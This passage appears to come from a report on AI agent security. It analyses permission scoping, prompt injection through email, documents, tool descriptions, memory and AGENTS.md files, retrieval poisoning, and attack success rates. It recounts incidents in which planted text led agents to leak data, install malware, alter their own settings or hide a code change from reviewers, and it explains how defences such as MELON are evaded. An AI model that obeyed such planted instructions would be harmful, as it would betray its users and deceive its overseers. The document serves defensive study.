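Authority that has spread along a chain is also hard to take back. A token exchange does not closely link the new token to the old one, so cancelling the employee's token does not necessarily cancel the tracking agent's. According to Zhou and Zhang, a sub-agent can carry on after the agent that started it has changed its plan. South describes a trade-off between two ways of narrowing a token's permissions. Token exchange requires a request to a central server at each step, which takes time but makes it easier to withdraw permission. With *macaroons* and *biscuits*,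 two other kinds of token, an agent can add restrictions without contacting the issuer, but if the user later changes her mind, there is no immediate way to cancel all the tokens derived from the first.

### Document permissions in a search index

A retrieval pipeline has the same problem before any user asks a question. If 200 employees can each read a different part of the company's file store, the crawler must be able to read all of those parts. Every search must therefore return only documents the user can read, which is possible only if the index also stores the documents' permissions, as in Microsoft's SharePoint project.

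*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three places to put the restriction:

- *Metadata filtering* stores the permissions with each piece of text and applies them during the search. It becomes fragile when policies are complex or change often, since one change can affect every piece of a document.
- *Post-retrieval filtering* searches everything and removes the forbidden pieces before the model receives them. It is the easiest to build, but if the filter fails, nothing else stands between those pieces and the model.
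- *Separate indexes* for different classes of document give the strongest isolation. They also require duplicate copies, and their number grows quickly as the combinations of permissions multiply.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a result by Namboothiri that searching first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of basic queries. This suggests that the filter has to remove forbidden text in most searches, so even a rare failure would matter. The model did not necessarily receive the text each time, since a working filter would still remove it. Filtering after the search can also make answers worse. If the search fetches ten passages and the employee may read only two of them, the model gets two, even if the eleventh and twelfth were relevant and she was allowed to read them.

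Some developers have a model work out who may read what, instead of relying on recorded permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey, reports discouraging results for this approach. One AI-driven filter reached 85% accuracy over 389 queries but scored lower than a simple fixed filter on a measure that combines missed and mistaken detections. Another filter, designed to catch confidential company material, found only 74.35% of it when users left the project's name out of their question. Recorded permissions, in turn, are only as reliable as their labels. The survey describes one defence that remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels.

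Copied permissions also go out of date. In a preview version dated 1 May 2026, Microsoft added a feature to its SharePoint indexer that updates changed permissions on each successful run for items with their own permissions. If Microsoft's service cannot evaluate permissions during a search, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list. Microsoft also offers a remote SharePoint source that applies document permissions without extra configuration. None of these features removes text that the assistant has already retrieved. Zhou and Zhang warn that a cached result can remain available after access to its source ends, as might happen with a summary saved in last week's conversation.

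Shared conversations need an even smaller overlap. South imagines a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data under the officer's permissions and could post it where everyone in the chat can see it. Its answers should use only data that the agent and every member of the chat are allowed to read, which is A ∩ U₁ ∩ U₂ and so on. In an October 2025 paper, South found no standard method for enforcing this.

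### An outsider with the user's authority

The overlap rule prevents Charlie from using a powerful agent to read the chief executive's salary, because it takes his own permissions into account. It doesn't consider the permissions of whoever wrote an email or document the agent reads, so A ∩ U ∩ T is the same set whether the employee's request or a stranger's planted text led the model to make the call. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the human user's authority. They treat it as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is led to use that authority for someone who should not have it.

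The rule still limits the damage. In the folder example, an agent that follows planted text can reach three folders instead of ten, or one if the system also limits the agent to its task. But the benefit depends on whose agent reads the text. Under the arrangement that passed Okta's test, an instruction planted in a document could make Charlie's agent reveal only Charlie's salary, but could make Bob's agent change everyone's salary.

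Limiting the agent to its task helps more, but some harmful calls fit the task. Muruaga tested a system that checks each call against a task declared in advance. He inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether a model would fall for an attack. The check cut successful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

Some attacks are likely to remain, as the refund example shows. The employee and the assistant are both allowed to issue refunds, and dealing with a missing parcel may well require one. If customer 4417's email causes the model to refund a parcel that actually arrived, the call is still within all three sets.

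## Why everything an agent reads belongs to its attack surface

A customer who obtains an undeserved refund by email has not logged in to anything. The argument for counting her email as part of the assistant's attack surface has three premises:

1. The model's output decides which calls the harness makes with the credential.
2. The text that the model reads affects its output, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data.
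3. Outsiders can write some of that text.

If all three conditions hold, anyone who can write text that the model reads may be able to use the identity's authority. The attempt can still fail if the model ignores the planted text or a check outside the model refuses the call. But an administrator who lists only logins and keys as ways into the payment system has overlooked the text that the model reads.

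David C made the point in premise 2 when he compared prompt injection with SQL injection. He argues that a model only predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures make attacks harder without ruling them out. Anthropic has said something similar about its coding agent, Claude Code. The security company Ox Security showed that a malicious tool server could obtain a secret file from Claude Code after the user had permanently allowed it to read a harmless one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, Anthropic replied that a model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort heuristic and not a security boundary. How much premise 2 matters in practice depends on how often models obey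 planted text.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would solve only part of the problem. The email has to affect the support assistant's tool calls, because it contains the order number and the complaint. If the customer falsely writes that her parcel never arrived, the model may mistakenly refund her, as a human clerk could, even if it follows no instructions in the email.

David C concludes that developers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the support assistant could not issue refunds while handling a customer's email, because customers cannot issue refunds.

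### An assistant that only answers questions

Premise 1 seems to hold even for an assistant that has no tools for sending or changing anything. Suppose the company runs a second assistant for its staff, which searches internal documents and answers in a chat window. Its credential can read those documents, and its answers can carry their contents out of the company.

Many chat windows display images. The browser requests each image from the address given in the model's answer, and that address can contain almost any text. If a planted instruction leads the model to write an image address that points to an attacker's server and ends with confidential figures, the server receives the figures as soon as the browser tries to load the image. A link can carry the same data, but someone has to click on it.

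The ForcedLeak attack on Agentforce, an agent sold by the software company Salesforce, used an image to extract data. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), an article on research by Noma Security, describes the attack. The attacker submitted instructions through a web form for sales enquiries, and they became a record in the customer database. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, it looked up sensitive records and sent them out in an image address. Salesforce restricted where its pages could load content from, but its list of approved domains still included the one that received the data. Data can leave the same way through any assistant whose answers can include images, even if it can only answer questions.

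The company can close it by displaying answers as plain text. If the harness also searches only for what the employee typed, the model's output no longer determines any call, and premise 1 is false for this assistant. But a planted document could still contain a false refund limit, and the employee might believe the answer and issue the refund herself. The attacker would then be using the employee's authority instead of the assistant's. This assistant is much safer than one that issues refunds, but its documents still need protection.

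### An assistant that reads only internal documents

Premise 3 can hold even for an assistant that never opens a web page or an outsider's email. Companies usually call a document "internal" because of where they keep it, and outsiders may have written some of the text. A support ticket quotes the customer's complaint, an employee forwards a supplier's email, and a shared folder may hold job applications. In ForcedLeak, the planted instructions were already in the company's own customer database when the agent read them.

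Cutting an agent off from the internet doesn't guarantee that it reads only the company's words either. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its internet access turned off. The project Codex was working on used a malicious software library written by NVIDIA's security team. When the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment, it created an AGENTS.md file, which coding agents read for instructions about a project. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers.

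OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. NVIDIA accepts that the attacker in this scenario can already run code. OpenAI's reply is reasonable about the damage, but the test shows that an outsider's words can reach an agent without internet access.

Premise 3 is false only if everyone who can write to the collection is also allowed to use the assistant's authority. A handful of policy documents that only three senior managers can edit comes close to meeting this condition. An attacker would then need a manager's help or control of a manager's account.

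### Who can write each input

The table sorts an agent's inputs by who can write them, beginning with those open to anyone.

| Input | Who can write it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email, web forms and web pages | Anyone | When a task or search leads to it |
| Indexed documents | Anyone who can save to a folder that the crawler visits, or whose words an employee copies there | When a search matches it |
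| Tool results | Whoever runs the tool, and anyone who can write the data it returns | After the tool call |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher, and anyone who takes over its server | Before the first tool call |
| Stored memory | The agent, influenced by anything it has read | In later sessions |
| Instruction files in project folders | The project's contributors, and any program that can write to the folder | Usually when the agent starts work |

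A copy of a web page is no more trustworthy than the page itself. Codex normally searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI tells users that this reduces their exposure to planted instructions, but that they should still treat the results as untrusted. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that planted text may work without any input from the user, as could happen with an assistant that sorts incoming mail by itself.

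Tool results can mislead developers, because a reputable service may return text that strangers wrote. In the DockerDash attack, the attacker published a software package with instructions in its metadata, the descriptive data that comes with it. Docker's AI assistant inspected the package and ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. In another attack, ContextCrush, a coding assistant fetched documentation that contained hidden instructions to read local files and post them on a public page that the attacker controlled. Help Net Security reports both attacks and Noma's finding that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data.

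*Tool descriptions* sit in the system message, so they reach the model even if it never uses the tool. An attacker can therefore use one tool's description to try to influence calls to other tools, an attack researchers call *tool poisoning*. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) examines seven programs that load tool descriptions, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and notes that few studies have compared how these programs behave in practice.

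A tool's description can also change after someone has approved the tool. Noma points out that an agent set to use the latest version of an MCP server fetches any new version each time it loads. The server's owner may even change. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security looked up 5,095 server addresses from public registries and found that more than 2% no longer led to a server. Some of those addresses were for sale, and a buyer could use one to impersonate the missing server and supply its tool descriptions.

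*Skills* are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They usually stay the same until somebody updates them, which protects against silent changes. But Noma considers them harder to monitor than MCP tools, because a log can show that a skill loaded without showing which later actions it caused.

*Stored memory* lets text from one conversation affect another. Suppose the support assistant saves notes for later use, and a customer's email leads it to note that her refunds need no delivery check. Even if the company deletes the email, the note will still be there next month when another employee asks about her. The note will also look like the assistant's own work unless the harness recorded which email prompted it.

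In SC Media, an author from the security company Sophos compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that opens in every session and advises companies to log each write to memory as a security event. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups poisoned memory with poisoned documents because both can persist across queries or sessions. Constantin's July round-up, *AI agent security* (2026), lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack that separate research teams had published within about ten days.

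*Instruction files* pose a different problem because the agent is supposed to obey them. Training a model to ignore instructions in data helps little if the harness presents the file as instructions. README files, which tell developers how to set up a project, pose a similar problem because coding agents often follow their steps. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports tests in which malicious steps disguised as ordinary setup led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases.

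Real attackers also use project folders. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file for coding tools. Its analysts linked the file to a known threat actor, and security scanners missed it for several days. The code editor processes the file when a user opens the folder, so the attack doesn't depend on a model following instructions in the file.

### Retrieval poisoning

A planted document in a large index has no effect until a search retrieves it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. Let D be the documents in the index, Q the user's question, P the planted document and R the answer the attacker wants.

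- The *retrieval condition* requires P to be among the k passages that the retriever returns for Q from D with P added. Most retrievers of this kind use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. P therefore has to resemble the question more closely than most of the genuine documents do.
- The *generation condition* requires the model to answer R when it receives P as context for Q.

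For a single planted document, the chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(output changes | retrieved)

A planted document must be retrieved and must then change the model's answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but gives the model no reason to change its answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote one part of each document for the retriever and another for the model. They added five documents per question to about 2.7 million genuine ones and got the intended wrong answer to 97% of their target questions from one dataset. Their attacker could not read the index or query the retriever or the model. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use the two conditions.

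Newer experiments show how much these attacks depend on retrieval. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added planted instructions to eleven document collections, and ordinary questions never retrieved them. They then used an automated search to find a string of about ten tokens to put in front of the instructions, which placed the planted text among the top five results for nearly every question in most collections. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but attacks failed more often when many genuine documents closely matched the question.

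This attack requires the attacker to anticipate the question and to know or guess which embedding model the company uses. A string prepared for one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results, and they acknowledge that either might reduce the threat.

An agent that retrieves a planted instruction may still not follow it. Chang and colleagues planted emails in a real company's archive and asked agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ordinary questions about it. In one test, the planted email told the agent to run a program that stole login keys. Searches almost always found the email, but a single agent ran the program in only 2% to 4% of trials. When several agents shared the work, the rate rose to as much as 80%, probably because the agent that ran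 the code received it from another agent and never saw the email.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one planted document per question, with no instructions in it. Each document presented a false claim as a recent update to earlier beliefs. Success rates ranged from 61% to 91% across three datasets and four small open models. But for the dataset with the highest rates, the study indexed fewer than 130 of about 2.7 million genuine passages, which made the planted document much easier to retrieve. The results are therefore better evidence about the generation condition than about attacks on a large company's index.

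In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks against defences. They found that older methods, including PoisonedRAG, put the target question in the planted document, so a simple filter for the question cut their success below 12%. The CamoDocs documents leave the question out and mix false claims with accurate text. With ten documents per question, the attack's average success rate across seven defences was 61.80% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.09% against Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller commercial models.

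The strongest of these defences also discarded much of the useful evidence. On questions about fictional events, which a model cannot answer from its training data, it removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents. Accuracy without any attack fell from 29.13% to 5.79%.

The type of search also matters. In *RAGuard* (2026), planted documents had no success against keyword search even when they made up 20% of the collection. But the attackers had designed them for embedding-based search, and *RAGuard* warns that the test does not represent a realistic attack on a system that uses both. This result is weak evidence that keyword search is safe, since an attacker who expected it could choose the documents' words to suit it.

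For the support assistant, retrieval poisoning mainly threatens the refund policy and other indexed documents. The assistant reads the customer's email because the employee asked it to handle that message, so an attacker can meet the retrieval condition without getting the email into any search results.

### Planted instructions found in use

In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for planted instructions on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

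Many of the remaining instructions were not really attacks. Some jokingly asked AI assistants to change their tone, and some asked them to add context to a summary. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several told agents to delete the user's files. Google judged these malicious attempts unsophisticated, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners.

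A Google study found that malicious instructions on web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the percentage shows a trend but not how common such pages are. The study also missed unusually worded instructions and most social media, and it did not cover private email.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including conventional code libraries and components that developers connect to agents. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, compared with 16% that ran code during installation or loading. For agent skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

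The 22% is a share of only the flagged servers. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* gives a figure closer to an overall rate, with about 3.3% of server builds showing at least one sign of planted instructions or manipulated output. The two figures are compatible because Island's covers a much wider population. These signs are not confirmed attacks, and both companies sell security products.

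In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. Its software had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious package, and the researchers traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The company published its findings on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the file targeted Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

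Nobody established how the file got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assumed a browser had downloaded it from a compromised website. That is possible, because common browsers let a page save a file to Downloads without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* notes that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed this with a harmless demonstration. Operating systems ask before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that prompt.

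Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and installed the package. This worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The new settings applied to every later Codex session on the computer, so a file in one folder could affect work in all the others.

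The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code. It worked about half the time and captured the user's login token. According to Help Net Security, about half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. An agent could therefore visit the page that saves the file and later follow the file's instructions without a person seeing either step.

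Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This seems too generous to the design. Codex already distinguishes trusted folders from others, so OpenAI could presumably have it distrust instruction files in a folder where any website can save one.

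## How well models resist planted instructions

Developers now train models to ignore instructions planted in emails, web pages and tool results, and the newest models do this much better than those of a year ago. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in July 2026, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Whether the published figures justify expecting the next model or two to make a company's support assistant safe without further work depends on what the testers counted and how hard the attackers tried.

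### What an attack success rate measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of test attempts in which the model takes the action the attacker wanted. Researchers typically give an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, and plant an instruction for a different task in something the agent has to read. If the agent carries out the planted task in 12 of 400 runs, the rate is 3%.

An agent can have a low attack success rate and still be useless. The support assistant can't stop at anything suspicious, because it needs the order number from a customer's email even if the same email contains an attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured how often agents finished the user's task. With one small model, a filter called PromptGuard cut the success rate of one attack from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent then finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks, about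 half as many as it did under attack without the filter.

The rate also depends on the attacker. In a *static* test, researchers use a fixed list of planted texts, often ones that worked on earlier models. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker rewrites the text based on how the agent responds, or designs it to get around a known defence. A model can do well on a fixed list because its training covered similar wording, but still fail against a new approach. Attackers can try again in practice too, for example by sending another email to the support address if the first one fails.

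Studies are difficult to compare. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, and concludes that existing defences only partially reduce the risk.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations showed how much the choice of attacker matters when testing defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user is the attacker. For most of them, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly tried candidate texts, scored the results and used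 the scores to write better candidates. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request helped little.

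Training the model on known attacks did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack also got past separate filter models, which scan text for attacks before or after the main model runs. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

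The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who knew the design succeeded 95% of the time by writing texts that triggered no malicious action in the second run.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together broke every scenario, while the automated search broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it.

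These results show that a defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list may offer almost no protection against a determined attacker. They don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails will work, because the attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to a support address would lack: large computing budgets and, against the filters, a confidence score after each attempt.

### Training on more attacks

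A developer might respond by generating thousands of new attacks and training the model on them. In November 2026, researchers tested this approach with two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that train a language model to write injections. In 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

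He and colleagues then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. Under the most successful attack, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed 47.5% of the time, while the other version failed 27.5% of the time.

The larger collection gave weaker protection in three of four combinations of model and training method, but the samples were small. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports a gap of 19 tasks against 11 on Qwen3-4B. In the other three combinations, the difference was only one or two tasks, once in the larger collection's favour. This is reasonable evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't reliably improve protection, but weak evidence that it reduces protection.

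He and colleagues think the main problem was repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it everywhere. Both programs reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's model could earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built, sorts successful attacks by strategy and rewards the attacking model for finding new ones. Its collection of 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B was the largest, and models trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest failure rates in all four combinations. So a large collection can work well if its attacks are varied enough, although differences in size and sampling may also have contributed to the low failure rates.

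The full system also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, static attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. With up to about 250 attempts per task, the stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 2.5% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model, compared with 17.5% to 92.5% before training.

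That is a large improvement, but the attackers were fairly weak. They used a model with only 4 billion parameters and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. In the same test, the stronger attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time against a version of MetaSecAlign, the defence that Nasr and colleagues broke 96% of the time. The test conditions differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a better attacker could also succeed considerably more often against PIPETTE.

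### Cheaper models and flagships

A company that handles thousands of support emails a day may well choose a cheaper model than the one with the best security results. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit of software for building agents, also compares 27 models. The twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action at a mean rate of 60.3%, and the fifteen flagships at 18.9%.

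The planted texts in this comparison presented the dangerous action as necessary for the user's task, which can make models much more likely to obey. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, never obeyed a crude version of the attack but obeyed the task-related version 57.1% of the time. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A company that tested its assistant only with crude attacks could easily conclude, wrongly, that the assistant was safe.

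Individual models varied widely. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, made the unauthorised attempt every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 98% of the time. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Some flagship models also made the attempt often, so a company cannot infer a model's resistance from its price.

Mellafe Zuvic counted attempted breaches in a sandbox that no money or real secrets could leave. A real payment system might have refused some of the calls. The comparison comes from one independent researcher and gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two groups. Mellafe Zuvic also inferred from cost which models companies would use for high-volume work, without data on actual use. The direction of the result is plausible, but the ratio of about three to one could be quite different with another selection of models.

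### What developers publish

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the document that reports the model's safety tests. It uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that gives attackers 15 attempts per scenario. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded within those attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Other companies' models did worse in the July test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates of 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best of these models, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. The two less capable GPT-5.6 models reached 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, though an outside company designed the benchmark.

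Results can also differ greatly between uses of the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% only to 57.1%. According to *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for the later model Mythos Preview, attacks on that model succeeded in 1 of 148 browser environments, compared with about 80% for Opus 4.6.

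OpenAI publishes less detail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly in the chat, but higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, as they would with the support assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in its section on alignment, that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to a result of zero in 129 browser scenarios.

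Google's model card for Gemini 3.x contained no injection results when VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents in mid-2026. Outside tests of Gemini have produced different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an attack success rate of zero in Mellafe Zuvic's comparison, but in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 ran as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two tests used different model versions and attacks, so a company using Gemini would have to run its own.

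### What 200 attempts can do

Even a low rate can be a problem if attempts are cheap. Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. Suppose each email to the support assistant has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 emails fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

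1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attacker with 200 emails would therefore succeed about 87% of the time. Developers' own figures show that attempts are not really independent:

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |

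In each case, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. To take an extreme example, if a model always failed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest, the attacker's success rate would average 1% across scenarios, whether they tried once or 200 times in each. So 87% is probably too high an estimate for an attacker who keeps trying to break one particular task.

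Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure can improve later attempts. The attacker can also make the early attempts on their own account with the same model, where the company never sees them.

A planted instruction that works on one company's agent may also work on another's. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested the best emails they had developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, on other models. The emails succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. After one success, an attacker may therefore need far fewer than 200 attempts against the next company.

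### Whether resistance can ever be complete

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some attacks would remain however good models became. Applied to the support assistant, the argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts outside the message. A refund may be right only if the parcel really did go missing.
2. The agent cannot verify all of these facts before it has to decide.
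3. An attacker can write the same message that an honest person would write if the facts were true.
4. An agent that has exactly the same information in both cases will act with the same probability in both.

If this probability is *p*, the agent wrongly pays the dishonest customer with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest one with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that never pays the dishonest customer therefore never pays the honest one either. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

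The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about how often premises 2 and 3 hold together. The best reply is that the company can add checks, such as letting the assistant consult the courier's delivery record. An honest customer and a liar may then no longer look the same to the assistant, in which case the proof doesn't apply to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and don't claim that every deployment has indistinguishable cases, but they expect these cases to become more common as agents work more independently. Some seem hard to eliminate. For example, a customer whose parcel was stolen from the doorstep can send the same email as one who invents the theft, and the courier will have recorded a delivery for both.

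Their main experiment gives the reply considerable support. The user asked an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read or summarise messages. A second copy of the same model then wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a reply, with up to 15 versions in each of three runs. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original, unoptimised emails. The successful emails most often quoted a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The surrounding software could have checked the user's sent mail for that message. The assistant's standing instructions also told it to act without asking the user, which removed another possible check.

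The experiment shows that an attack can look like an ordinary email. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing emails that claimed false authority from nearly identical neutral ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A filter that examines only the email has no information about what the user authorised.

Explicit limits reduce some of these mistakes. In another test, a colleague's message asked the assistant to do something it was allowed to do and also to write to an outsider, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of 100 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that external messages needed approval, neither model did. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

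Public tests mostly examine attacks that clearly work against the user. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. In every scenario, the attacker's action was plainly against the user's interests, such as hiding an email about a contract deadline. A model could learn to resist all such attacks and still be unable to judge less clear cases, such as a disputed refund.

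Many specialists nevertheless doubt that prompt injection will disappear. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it might never be fully solved, and David C regards language models as inherently confusable. Schneier on Security calls prevention impossible in the general case but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. The impossibility argument is compatible with that progress because it doesn't imply that agents will face undecidable cases at any minimum rate. Nor does it imply that accepting a false claim is as harmful as rejecting a true one. A shop may accept some dishonest claims for small refunds and ask for more evidence before paying a large one. A better model can also learn to ignore an instruction to send the refund to a stranger's account, even though it still can't determine which customer is lying about what happened at the doorstep.

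## The confused deputy and how far it describes an AI agent

Ordinary programs misused their permissions on behalf of strangers long before language models existed. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*, after Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Many researchers now also use the name for AI agents that obey planted text. The comparison matters in practice because engineers know how to repair the original kind of confused deputy, and the same repair might work for agents.

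### Hardy's compiler

Hardy tells a story, which he calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its customers could run a *compiler*, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX.

1. Tymshare's engineers wanted the compiler to record which features of the programming language customers used. It kept these statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in that directory.
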